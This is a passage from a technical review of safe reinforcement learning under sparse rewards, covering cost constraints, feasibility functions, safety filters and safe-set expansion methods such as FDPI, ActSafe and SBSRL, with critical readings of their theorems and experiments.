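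Training the reinforcement learning policy took 91 to 132 minutes. Dynamic programming, which calculates a policy from a model of the environment, took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ, so even ten values would take less than 20 minutes. On successful runs, the reinforcement learning policy used 6% less propulsion than the dynamic programming policy in one of the four layouts and 14% to 32% more in the other three. In one layout, it missed a shortcut through a gap. The researchers suspect that the staged training, which starts from a very safe policy, made it too cautious.

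The amount of data each method used is more revealing than the time it took. Dynamic programming needed only about 25,000 simulated moves for its model, because an action has the same effect everywhere on the plane. A single round of trial runs in the third stage could take 15,000 moves. The problem itself therefore required little data, and the learning method accounted for most of the data used. However, dynamic programming relied on having a map of the forbidden zones and knowing that actions have the same effect everywhere. Its computing time also grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

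### Subgoals

Dividing a long task into shorter ones gives the agent rewards along the way. Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, used this idea in a two-level algorithm called HiLiTE. The upper level chooses the next subgoal from a short list and enforces the cost limit. The lower level tries to reach that subgoal, receiving an intrinsic reward when it arrives and a penalty for any cost it incurs before then. They rejected the usual reward for getting closer to the subgoal because, when cost also matters, that reward can encourage the agent not to arrive.

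In the Four Rooms test of HiLiTE, the agent earned 1,000 for reaching the goal and incurred a cost of 10 for each step into a pit, with a cost limit of 30. The short route crossed many pits, so the agent had to find a long detour. Over about 200,000 episodes, neither of two constrained methods without a hierarchy met the limit, while HiLiTE earned as much as a hierarchical agent with no constraint. In a second grid, the agent earned 5,000 for reaching the goal after collecting a key and 1,000 for reaching it without the key. There, the two methods without a hierarchy met limits of 60 and 90 but earned far less than HiLiTE.

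The third test, a continuous world with puddles, came closest to what the gradient predicts. One method failed to reach the goal under the constraint. The other did better at first while violating the constraint, but stopped reaching the goal as it learned to comply.

Neither of these methods uses an adaptive multiplier, so the experiments are evidence about constrained learning in general rather than the Lagrangian method. Pankayaraj and Varakantham partly blame inaccurate cost estimates, a separate problem. The researchers had also marked useful subgoals on the map for HiLiTE, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy rather than from those hints.

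### What a perfect multiplier would leave unsolved

The problem would be hard even without these optimisers' faults. Suppose λ always took its ideal value at once and the agent never became more cautious than the budget required. Suppose also that the agent knows the harmless action in each state of the corridor and, when it explores, picks at random between the other two. Only one exploring episode in 1,024 reaches the reward and the rest hit a hazard, so a budget of 0.01 allows exploration in about 1% of episodes. The search would therefore take about 102,000 episodes. With an ordinary multiplier, the agent might stop advancing and never find the reward.

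An intrinsic reward would encourage the agent to move, but the same cost penalty would still apply. At λ = 10, a trip with a novelty bonus of 1 and a cost of 2 scores −19, the same as the route to the target. The agent needs both a bonus that directs its search and a multiplier that falls quickly. If both worked perfectly, it would need only the 500 or so episodes of directed search, a number no optimiser can reduce without more information.

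## Why cost estimates worsen as the agent gets safer

All the methods so far rely on an estimate of how much harm a policy will do. An agent learns what causes accidents mainly by having them, so the safer it gets, the less data it collects for that estimate. Costs can therefore become as sparse as rewards.

### Estimating a rare accident

Suppose an agent has an accident with probability p in each episode and estimates p from n episodes. The standard error of its estimate, as a fraction of p, is

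√((1 − p) / (np)).

With 10,000 episodes and an accident rate of 1%, the agent has about 100 accidents, and the relative error of its risk estimate is about 10%. At a rate of 0.01%, it has one accident on average, and the relative error is about 100%. In 37% of such runs, it would have no accidents and would estimate the risk as zero. It would need a million episodes to bring the error back to 10%. A robot that acts ten times a second in episodes of 1,000 steps would take more than three years to complete them.

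Whether this matters depends on the limit. The absolute error shrinks from 0.1 percentage points to 0.01, so it becomes easier to check that an agent is within a limit of 1%. But if the limit is 0.01%, or zero, 10,000 episodes are far too few to show whether the agent meets it.

The agent also has to learn which actions led to its accidents. A hundred accidents may show that a robot clips pillars when it turns late, but a single one probably won't. In the ten-step corridor, one hit was enough because each action always had the same result and the agent kept a perfect record. With noisy motors, the same action can have different results, and a neural network doesn't keep a perfect record of them.

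### The feasibility function

Algorithms that aim for no violations at all often learn a *feasibility function*, an estimate of whether a state leads to a violation under the current policy. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop, for example, is already in an infeasible state. (This is a property of states, unlike relaxed and strict feasibility.)

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1:

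F(s) = E[γ^τ],

where τ is the number of steps from state s to the first violation. F is 1 if s is itself a violation and 0 if no violation ever follows. With γ = 0.97, the value they use for costs, a certain violation ten steps ahead gives 0.74 and one a hundred steps ahead gives 0.05. The agent can learn F from single steps, because F satisfies the recursion

F(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[F(s′)],

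where c(s) is 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. After a crash, the agent raises its estimate for the state just before it, then for the state before that, and so on. If the data contain no crash, F = 0 everywhere fits them perfectly, however dangerous the environment is.

A neural network hardly ever outputs exactly zero, so Yang and colleagues treat a state as feasible if its estimate is at most 0.1. Even with perfect estimates, this threshold would count a state as feasible when a violation is certain to happen but is 76 or more steps away.

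Could the agent learn more from each violation? Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, replace c(s) with a number that grows with the size of the violation, so a car that strays a metre out of its lane scores higher than one that strays a centimetre. They prove that the recursion still has exactly one solution. The graded score makes better use of the violations that do occur, but in its exact form every safe state still scores zero, so the agent learns nothing from a near miss. (The smoothed form that they use in practice gives a small positive score close to the limit.)

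### The safety paradox

Yang and colleagues argue that learning a feasibility function, F, is partly self-defeating. A safer policy produces fewer violations, which makes the estimate of F less accurate, and training on a less accurate estimate makes the policy less safe. They call this the *safety paradox* and use two theorems to support the claim that safer policies lead to less accurate estimates.

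The first theorem concerns an agent that starts K independent runs from the same infeasible state and averages γ^τ over them. The expected error, as a fraction of F, is at most

|ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of τ. The bound therefore rises when the time to the first violation becomes longer or more variable.

A longer time is what one would expect from a safer policy. The second theorem shows that the time also becomes more variable, where "safer" means less likely to move closer to a violation at the next step. It assumes the following:

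- There is a measure of distance to a violation, such as the gap between a robot and the nearest obstacle, and it changes by only a limited amount per step.
- Far from a violation, the time the agent takes to cover the first stretch of that distance is only weakly correlated with the time it takes to cover the rest.
- Both of the policies in the comparison will eventually cause a violation, and at each step they are at least as likely as not to move closer to one.

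The paper's example is a random walk. Suppose the agent starts ten steps from a hazard, and at each step moves towards it with probability p and away from it otherwise. The mean time to a violation is 10/(2p − 1) and the variance is 40p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. The paper's variance is ten times too large for this distance because it squares the distance, but this does not affect the direction of the result. The error can be calculated exactly for this walk, so the table compares it with the bound for γ = 0.97 and K = 100 runs, giving both as fractions of F.

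| Chance of moving towards the hazard | Mean steps to violation | Standard deviation | Actual error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 0.06 | 5.2 |
| 51% | 500 | 1,118 | 0.16 | 4.8 billion |

An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so the bound can rise even when the error does not. Here the error rises about twentyfold, but the bound rises far faster. Most of the gap comes from the bound's second term, which stays the same however many runs the agent makes, while the actual error shrinks towards zero as the runs increase. The term appears because the proof approximates the average of γ^τ by raising γ to the average of τ.

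The assumptions also exclude the policies that matter most, such as a robot with a 99.99% chance of never crashing, because τ is infinite in most of its runs. The simple arithmetic works better for such a robot. If a crash follows from some state with probability q after a fixed number of steps, and otherwise never happens, the relative error in F is √((1 − q)/(qK)), the same formula as for the accident rate. The first half of the paradox therefore holds more widely than the theorems show.

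No theorem covers the second half of the argument, that worse cost estimates make the policy less safe. If they do, the resulting accidents also provide new data, so the policy should become unsafe repeatedly rather than decline steadily. The training curves fit this pattern, since without the remedy the algorithm's cost still spiked at the end of training.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had already described similar relapses in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Even on toy problems, their agents periodically returned to catastrophic states because they forgot them as their policies changed. To prevent this, they trained a separate model to predict imminent catastrophes and penalised the agent according to those predictions. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also relies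 on memory, adding an intrinsic cost that raises the agent's cost estimates in dangerous regions where they would otherwise be too low. Memory helps an agent retain what it learned from past accidents, but it cannot provide data on accidents the agent has never had.

### A second policy that seeks violations

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues cause more violations on purpose. Their algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy, the *dual policy*, to violate the constraint as quickly and reliably as possible. When more than 95% of recent states appear feasible, the dual policy collects half of the data. The main policy is trained to maximise reward in states that appear feasible and to reduce the risk of a violation elsewhere.

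The dual policy visits hazards far more often than the main policy would, so its samples would distort the main policy's estimates. FDPI corrects for this by reweighting them. For each action that led to a sample, it divides the main policy's probability of choosing that action by the dual policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. If the dual policy was twice as likely to choose each of ten actions, the sample gets a weight of 1/1,024. Over hundreds of steps the weights could shrink to nearly zero, so FDPI also penalises the two policies for differing too much. In the trajectories shown in the paper, the main policy steers around the hazards, while the dual policy passes through them in the same arena.

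The tests of FDPI covered 14 Safety-Gymnasium environments, eight with Point and Car robots among hazards and six with walking, running or swimming robots under a speed limit. Each run lasted 2 million steps, with five random seeds per environment. The baselines were the same algorithm without a dual policy and seven others, some of them Lagrangian. All the algorithms used the same total number of samples, so data from FDPI's deliberate violations replaced ordinary data.

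Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly all environments by the end of training. The dual policy made them about ten times as common in most environments. The error in F was also much smaller with the dual policy in the four environments where the researchers measured it. Averaged over all 14 environments, FDPI had the lowest cost of any algorithm and was almost tied for the highest return. The table gives results for four environments, with cost measured as the average number of violating steps per episode over the last tenth of training.

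| Environment | Cost without dual policy | Cost with it | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

The improvement on the goal task is clear. On the box task and the hopper, the differences in cost are smaller than the spread between seeds, so the average over all environments is better evidence than either result alone.

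Further tests on eight environments suggest that violations help only in moderation. Starting the dual policy at 90% feasible states instead of 95% lowered the average cost from 0.3% to 0.1% of what unconstrained PPO incurred. Starting it at 50% raised the cost to 2%, possibly because the data then differed too much from the main policy's own data. Doubling the permitted distance between the two policies raised the cost to 6%.

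Yang and colleagues designed FDPI for simulators, where extra crashes do no damage. On a real robot, the crashes caused by the dual policy would damage the machine. For training on real machines, they suggest adding methods that permit violations only in a model of the environment.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a method that generates violations in a model. PROCO learns from existing records that contain no violations, or at most 100 violating steps. Such records are common because an operator usually stops a robot just before it hits something. The last recorded state then counts as safe, even though a collision was about to follow.

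PROCO trains several models of the environment on these records and uses a language model to write a cost function from a verbal description of the constraint. It then simulates what might have happened next and keeps the simulated runs that end in violations. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, adding PROCO to several existing algorithms reduced their violations.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) points out that an agent has to encounter potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate model of its environment. The model is the weak point because, when trained only on safe records, it will probably be least accurate near accidents. PROCO partly compensates by prompting the language model for a cost function that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe, so the simulation needs fewer steps to reach an unsafe state. If the function marks too many of the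 safe states in the records as unsafe, PROCO prompts the language model again.

### Sparse costs and sparse rewards

As an agent learns to avoid violations, it collects fewer examples of them, so its cost estimates get worse. Yang and colleagues note that sparse rewards do not create the same problem. Once a robot has reached its target, it can go there again, and each visit adds data about what works. Rewards are therefore usually scarce at the start of training, and violations towards the end.

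An agent that becomes cautious before it finds a reward has too little data to estimate either rewards or costs well. The robot that learned to stand still under Lagrangian training, for example, receives zero reward and zero cost at every step. FDPI's dual policy would keep the cost estimates accurate, but it searches for hazards, not the target. The experiments use dense rewards, so they do not test sparse rewards combined with rare costs.

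### Safety filters and false alarms

A *safety filter* checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it seems unsafe. Many filters use a learned *safety critic*, a network that estimates how dangerous each action is in each state, much as the feasibility function does for states.

Data from an accident can correct a filter that wrongly lets a dangerous action through. But if the filter wrongly blocks a safe action, the agent never sees what that action would have done, so the error can last forever. An agent with a cost budget could occasionally test blocked actions, as in the corridor, but an agent with a budget of zero could not.

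False alarms do the most harm when rewards are sparse. Suppose only one route leads to the reward, and the filter has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each action on it, independently of the others. A ten-step route then has a 90% chance of staying open, but a hundred-step route has only a 37% chance. If the filter wrongly blocks 10% of actions, these chances fall to 35% and 0.003%. With a dense reward, the agent could still earn something for the part of the route that remained open.

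A perfect filter would have no such effect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, so an ordinary algorithm can learn there without any risk. Since the filter never changes a safe action, the best safe policy remains available. The paper proves that finding the best policy in the filtered environment also finds the best safe policy in the original one.

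One of the filters tested with the Car robot on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks checked each action by simulating whether the robot could still come to a safe stop afterwards. The filtered robot had no violations while it learned the task, although this count excludes the earlier simulator training that produced the fallback policy. It earned at least as much reward as unfiltered agents, and it learned faster when they wasted time on crashes. The theorem doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, and both tasks gave dense rewards, so neither the theorem nor the experiments show that a filtered agent would find a sparse reward quickly.

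Learned filters are imperfect, and some exaggerate danger by design. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure and rejects actions that look too risky. The paper proves a limit on the probability of failure throughout training, although network errors early in training can break it. According to the paper, the method will also fail on difficult tasks, such as those where the agent struggles to keep its balance, without further assumptions.

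The critic may also be trained on the wrong data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that has to handle a bag without an accident. The critic learns from a policy that optimizes only for safety and may never grasp the bag. Its training data therefore includes few actions such as dragging the bag across the table, which the critic will have to evaluate when the robot does its task.

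#### A filter that blocked too much

In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Doan, Le and Ta (2025) show how much false alarms can hold back an agent with a sparse reward. Their agent sees a picture of a small grid, where it can turn left, turn right or move forward. It must get past one, two or three lava barriers to reach the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode, and only reaching the goal gives a reward.

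The first filter tested was an existing one that learns from related tasks which actions are consistently bad. It blocks any action that scores below the average for the current state. Unless all three actions score the same, at least one is below average, so the filter blocks something even where there is no lava nearby. Blocked actions got through only 5% of the time. In all three grids, the agent stayed near its starting point and earned no reward in 200,000 steps. The filter had already learned from two of these grids, so a lack of relevant experience was not the main problem.

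Doan and colleagues added a check on the state, so that the filter acts only near danger. They trained a network to turn each picture into a list of 50 numbers, using a *contrastive* method. It moves the lists for two pictures closer together if both states are safe or both are unsafe, and farther apart otherwise. The agent stores unsafe states and compares its current state with ten of them. If the average distance is small, the filter checks the proposed action; otherwise, the action goes ahead.

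With this check, the agent explored the whole grid and reached the goal. It earned more reward than every other agent in the grids with one and three barriers, although its results varied widely between runs in the grids with two and three barriers. It stepped into lava more often than the agent with the original filter, which barely moved, but much less often than the agents without a filter. The agents without a filter could also solve the task, so in such small grids the original filter was a bigger obstacle than the sparse reward.

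The state check reduces false alarms in places that look safe, but it needs examples of unsafe states, and it too will receive fewer new ones as the agent gets safer. The study also used only three seeds.

#### Filters that plan

A filter can also check an action by planning what the agent would do next. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that searches for a backup plan to bring the machine to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. If the filter finds a plan, it allows the action; otherwise, the agent follows the last one it found. The filter can therefore approve actions the agent has never tried, without any accident data, provided its model of the machine is good enough.

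*Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters* (Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues, 2025) combines such a filter with constrained learning in an algorithm called CASE. The agent learns a model of its environment and a policy that should meet the constraint, and the planning filter serves as a backup. CASE led to fewer violations during learning than other recent methods that learn a model and a constrained policy. Fewer violations alone do not show that the agent explores well, since the overcautious filter in the lava grids also reduced them.

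Planning changes the cause of false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. The model is unreliable in regions the agent has not explored, so a cautious filter finds no reliably safe plan there and blocks the action. Unlike a critic that has learned a wrong score, this filter can improve using only safe data, because the agent can use that data to refine its model.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a filter trained inside a model. The filter keeps the agent away from failures and from regions where the model is uncertain. As the agent collects data in the remaining region, the model becomes reliable over a larger area, so the next filter blocks less.

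In experiments by Eisele and colleagues, the agent had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the comparison methods. When it had to balance a pole on a cart and move the cart to a distant goal, it failed at most once per run and gradually learned to reach the goal, although the initial data came from far away from it. A simulated walker was harder because its state has 17 dimensions, compared with the cart's four. On that task, the agent matched PPO-Lagrangian but then stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet expand the reliable region efficiently in spaces of that size.

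## Enlarging the set of policies known to be safe

Under a safety constraint, the agent has to explore to learn what is safe as well as to find reward. The best policy may be one that the agent cannot yet show to be safe. Before running that policy, the agent has to collect data showing that it is safe, often in states where it expects no reward. The filter of Eisele and colleagues blocked fewer actions as such data improved its model. Other algorithms collect the data deliberately.

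### Why chasing reward is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot's only adjustable setting is its top speed, which ranges from 0 to 10. Its cost budget is 5. Its designers know that a top speed of 1 is safe, and that raising the top speed by 1 raises the expected cost by at most 1. The robot earns a reward only if it reaches its target before the episode ends, which requires a top speed of at least 6.

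After a few episodes at speed 1, the robot estimates the cost there as 2 ± 1. In the worst case the cost is 3, which leaves 2 to spare, so every speed up to 3 is safe. More episodes at speed 1 narrow the estimate to 2 ± 0.2 and raise the highest safe speed to 3.8. The robot then runs at 3.8 and finds a cost of 2.5 ± 0.2. This leaves 2.3 to spare and raises the highest safe speed to 6.1, so the robot can make its first delivery. Researchers call this process *expansion* of the safe set, and in this example the robot earns no reward during it.

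A robot that only seeks reward has no reason to try speed 3.8 instead of 1, because every speed it is allowed to use earns zero. It therefore neither finds the reward nor enlarges the safe set. Even with a dense reward, it can fail to reach the best speed. If the reward had a small peak at speed 2 and a much higher one at 6, the robot would settle at 2. Data from that speed might prove speeds up to 4.6 safe, but never 6. As and colleagues note that optimism, a standard way to explore for reward, does not address the need to enlarge the safe set.

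### How ActSafe expands the safe set

SWEET also enlarges its safe set as its uncertainty falls, but its basic version counts visits to each state, which is impossible when states are continuous. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, relies on smoothness instead. In its theoretical version, the agent uses a *Gaussian process* to learn how the environment responds to its actions. This statistical method gives each prediction an uncertainty that is small near the data and larger farther away. Any model of the environment that fits within these uncertainties counts as plausible. Each episode of the expansion phase works as follows.

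1. The agent works out the highest expected cost that each policy in the safe set could have under any plausible model.
2. It adds a new policy to the safe set if the policy is so similar to one already there that its cost must also be within budget.
3. It runs the safe policy that could pass through the most uncertain states and actions. The model's uncertainty serves as an intrinsic reward, and the task reward plays no part.
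4. It updates the model with the new data.

After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to the task reward and continues to judge costs pessimistically.

The similarity rule in step 2 is very strict because a slightly different action might change the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, and a safe policy is 20 under its cost budget. Suppose also that the random noise in each state has size 0.1, and that changing an action moves the next state by at most the same amount. A new policy that changes every action by an equal amount then satisfies the rule only if that amount is below about two millionths. At that rate, shifting every action by 0.1 would take about 50,000 expansions.

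As and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical algorithm is difficult to implement, and their practical version drops the similarity rule. It replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks trained on the same data, and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. A policy counts as safe if its predicted cost, plus a penalty for disagreement, is within budget. This version can learn from camera images and trains a policy with 750,000 parameters, but the theorem no longer applies to it.

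### What the theorem guarantees

As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. After the expansion phase, the agent's policy is also within ε of the best policy in the region that expansion can reach. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The dynamics and costs are smooth, so a small change in state or action has a limited effect.
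- The random noise follows a normal distribution.
- The model is *calibrated*, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie within its stated uncertainty everywhere.
- The agent starts with at least one safe policy.

The calibration assumption in turn requires the designer to know roughly how irregular the dynamics can be. If the designer underestimates the irregularity, the agent may be confident that a dangerous policy is safe.

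For episodes of T steps and H rounds of expansion, the number of exploration episodes n must satisfy

n / (γβ⁴) ≥ constant × (H + 1)T⁶ / ε².

Here γ measures the largest reduction in uncertainty about the dynamics that n episodes of data could bring, and β sets how wide the model's error margins must be. Both grow with n. Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64, so the number of episodes in the bound grows by at least that factor. If the permitted error also doubles, because a longer episode can earn more reward, the right-hand side grows by a factor of 16.

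The sixth power comes from three sources of error, each of which contributes a factor of T. The agent's uncertainty adds up over T steps, a wrong prediction at one step can affect the cost of all the later ones, and the agent plans its exploration with an imperfect model. Together these factors multiply the estimation error by T³. That error shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the number of episodes must grow as T⁶ to compensate.

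For T = 1,000, T⁶ is 10¹⁸, far beyond what any experiment could run. In finite environments, the bound of Liu and colleagues grows only as the cube of the episode length. The practical version of ActSafe learned in thousands of episodes, so the gap between the two bounds may be due more to a loose proof than to the difficulty of continuous environments.

Sparse rewards do not make the bound worse, because the agent ignores the task reward during expansion. But the guarantee does not cover safe policies that expansion cannot reach. If the delivery robot shook dangerously at speeds between 4 and 5, no amount of data would let it cross that gap, even if a speed of 6 were safe. The car at the intersection has the same problem, because it can safely go slowly or accelerate but cannot safely choose a speed in between.

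### ActSafe with sparse rewards

As and colleagues made the rewards sparser in three Safety Gym tasks. The agent controlled the Point robot from images, with the usual budget of 25 per episode. The paper describes the new tasks as having no shaping to guide the agent to the goal, but its reward formulas still include some shaping for two of them. The table gives distances in the simulator's units.

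| Task | Reward for success | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1 within 0.3 of the goal | For approaching the goal, once within 0.45 |
| Press a button | 1 within 0.1 of the button | None |
| Push a box | 1 when the box is within 0.3 of its target | For approaching the box, once within 0.5, and for moving the box towards its target from any distance |

ActSafe achieved substantially higher returns on all three tasks than a greedy version that collected data using only the task reward. In the paper's learning curves, returns stay in single figures on the goal and button tasks. The button task is the best evidence on sparse rewards, since the agent gets no signal until it is almost touching the button.

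ActSafe exceeded the budget only once, on the goal task. The researchers estimated each policy's cost by averaging over 50 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the budget more often.

They also tested a sparse version of the cartpole task, in which the agent earns a reward only when the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre. The constraint limits how far the cart may stray, and the researchers added a penalty for large actions. ActSafe explored for a million steps before it switched to the task reward. They compared it with three alternatives:

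- A greedy agent, which pursued only the task reward, learned nothing useful.
- An agent that explored with random actions also failed, even though it was free to break the constraint at first. Its data were too poor to produce a good model.
- An agent that added an uncertainty bonus to the task reward found a useful policy, but did worse than ActSafe.

These results show that directed exploration matters when rewards are sparse, but not how much expanding the safe set contributed. The intrinsic reward also helps the agent find the task reward, and the researchers did not measure the size of the safe set.

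Another comparison shows that the constraint can speed up exploration. OPAX, a similar algorithm with no safety constraint, had not explored the cartpole well enough after a million steps, but succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe found the reward sooner because it searched a smaller region. The constraint helped because the reward lies near the centre, inside the safe region. If the agent had needed to approach the edge of the track to earn a reward, the constraint would probably have slowed it down.

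#### The price of caution

A neural network with random initial weights cannot give useful estimates of its uncertainty. In the experiments with neural networks, the agent therefore began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing enforced the constraint. This is only 4% of the usual training run of 5 million steps, but a physical robot acting ten times a second would run for more than five hours without the constraint enforced.

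A simulator could replace the warm-up. In one test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of the goal task and then moved to another with different motor strength and floor damping. ActSafe stayed safe after the change, but versions without pessimism or without its cautious optimiser did not always. That optimiser uses a *barrier*, a penalty that rises steeply as the expected cost approaches the budget. With a Lagrangian method instead, the agent failed to stay within budget throughout training, even after the same warm-up.

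Caution also reduced the reward. On the standard Safety Gym tasks with dense rewards, ActSafe earned slightly less than LAMBDA, a less cautious method that also learns a model, but had a much lower safety cost, the benchmark's measure of unsafe behavior. The reward gap was somewhat larger with the four-legged Doggo robot. The experiments excluded Doggo's box task because all the comparison methods had failed on it.

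### Checking a sample of models

Finding the worst plausible model exactly is usually too hard, so ActSafe approximates it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with random sampling of models. Its algorithm, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every sampled model. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true environment, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference.

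The number of models that the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable multiplied it by 20, the agent would need about half a million models for four variables and about 80 billion for eight to be 95% sure that one is close enough. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. These were enough in practice, but too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

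SBSRL also explores differently from ActSafe, which ignores the task reward during expansion. SBSRL maximises the reward from the start, but requires the agent to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty in each episode. If the most rewarding policy already meets this minimum, the agent does no extra exploration. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring.

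The theorem again guarantees that every episode is safe and that the agent finds a near-optimal policy within the region it can reach through safe policies. The number of expansion rounds no longer appears in the bound, but the dependence on episode length is no better, because a constant in the proof contains the same factor of T⁶.

On a pendulum task, SBSRL learned faster than versions of ActSafe that spent the first three or five episodes on pure exploration. It also stayed within its limits on that task and a cartpole task, while a version that checked only the average model did not. Both tasks gave dense rewards, which favour SBSRL because the agent can learn about the environment while it pursues reward. With a sparse reward, every safe policy may earn zero at first. The agent would then have no reason to explore more than the minimum, and might expand its safe set more slowly than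 ActSafe.

The minimum is also hard to set. When Vignola and colleagues set it too high, no safe policy could satisfy it, so the algorithm soon stopped exploring and just maximised reward, which lowered performance on the pendulum. The effect could be much worse with a sparse reward, since the agent might stop exploring before it had found any reward.

SBSRL was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive to a goal behind some tyres. The safety constraint capped the energy lost in collisions at a level that allowed light contact. Training started with 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 episodes, the car improved on that policy and stayed within the safety limit in all three runs. Collecting the initial data was safe, unlike ActSafe's warm-up, but it required a policy that could already drive the car safely.

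### Saving computation instead of samples

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes eight times as long to process. This is a serious problem for machines with little computing power, such as planetary rovers. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only a few running totals, so an update takes the same time no matter how much data the agent has.

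The CoLSAFE-MDP algorithm applies to a finite grid and requires every step to be safe. The agent knows where each move leads, but not which squares are safe or rewarding. It starts with some safe squares and knows how much safety can change from one square to the next. It adds a new square to the safe set only if it can safely reach it and return. During the expansion phase, the agent ignores the reward and goes to the most uncertain safe square that borders a possibly safe one.

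The simpler estimate makes expansion more cautious. With the first experiment's settings, the uncertainty in a square's safety score is about 0.14 after 10 nearby measurements and still about 0.10 after 100. Averaging over neighbouring squares contributes 0.08 of this uncertainty, however many measurements the agent takes. The agent must subtract another 0.08 before it can declare an adjacent square safe, so it cannot expand through areas that are only slightly safer than the threshold.

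On a 20 × 20 grid, CoLSAFE-MDP found about as much reward as an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes. It needed more steps but much less computing time, and neither algorithm entered an unsafe square. A second test used a 40 × 40 grid of real terrain on Mars, where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP explored it in 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations, while the earlier algorithm took 10.73 seconds and had one violation.

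Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe squares on Mars as the earlier one, 1,979 against 674. The first figure cannot be right, because the grid has only 1,600 squares. The comparison would be uneven in any case, since the earlier algorithm deliberately stops expanding its safe set when the best route appears to lie inside it. The evidence that the new algorithm uses less computing time is convincing, but Murali and colleagues acknowledge that it is less sample-efficient. This is a poor trade-off for a robot whose slowest task is collecting data.

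### Does the agent need the whole safe set?

Expansion can waste samples on policies or places irrelevant to the task. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a case where an algorithm keeps testing options at the edge of the safe set even though the best option is already known to be safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of SafeOpt, a well-known early method, and calls its expansion "undirected".

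To address this, Turchetta and colleagues developed GoOSE, an algorithm that lets an ordinary, unsafe learning algorithm propose what to try next. If the proposal is known to be safe, the agent tries it. Otherwise, the agent collects only the data it needs to decide whether the proposal is safe. If the agent still can't tell, it rules the proposal out and asks for another. GoOSE keeps the worst-case guarantees of earlier methods and needed far less data than they did in experiments. Its original version for sequences of actions assumes that each action always has the same result, but *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this goal-directed approach to environments where results are random.

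This saves a lot when the reward is sparse but the agent knows where it is, so the objection is strong in that case. It is much weaker when the agent has to search for the reward, because less is saved. Suppose a robot must cross a field of 10,000 squares to a known target 50 squares away. If there is a direct safe route, the robot may need to prove little more than those 50 squares safe, while full expansion would cover the whole field. If the target could be anywhere, the robot would have to search half the field on average, so full expansion would cover only about twice as many squares.

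ActSafe's theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward function, but the agent doesn't use it until expansion is over. That is wasteful for a robot that knows its destination and only has to learn how to get there safely. SBSRL uses the reward earlier, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* combines reward, exploration and expansion in a single objective. With either approach, the agent has no guidance on where to expand if all the policies it can evaluate appear to earn no reward.

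*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also avoids learning the whole safe set in advance. The agent learns one value for each action, which combines its expected reward with the safety of the agent's current policy. Low safety caps this value, however high the expected reward. The agent therefore learns about safety in the states it reaches while pursuing reward, and it needs no initial safe set. But the safety guarantee applies only once learning has converged, and the reported near-zero violations come from tests after training. With a sparse reward, the agent would also need another reason to explore, because safe states that lead to no known reward would all look equally good.

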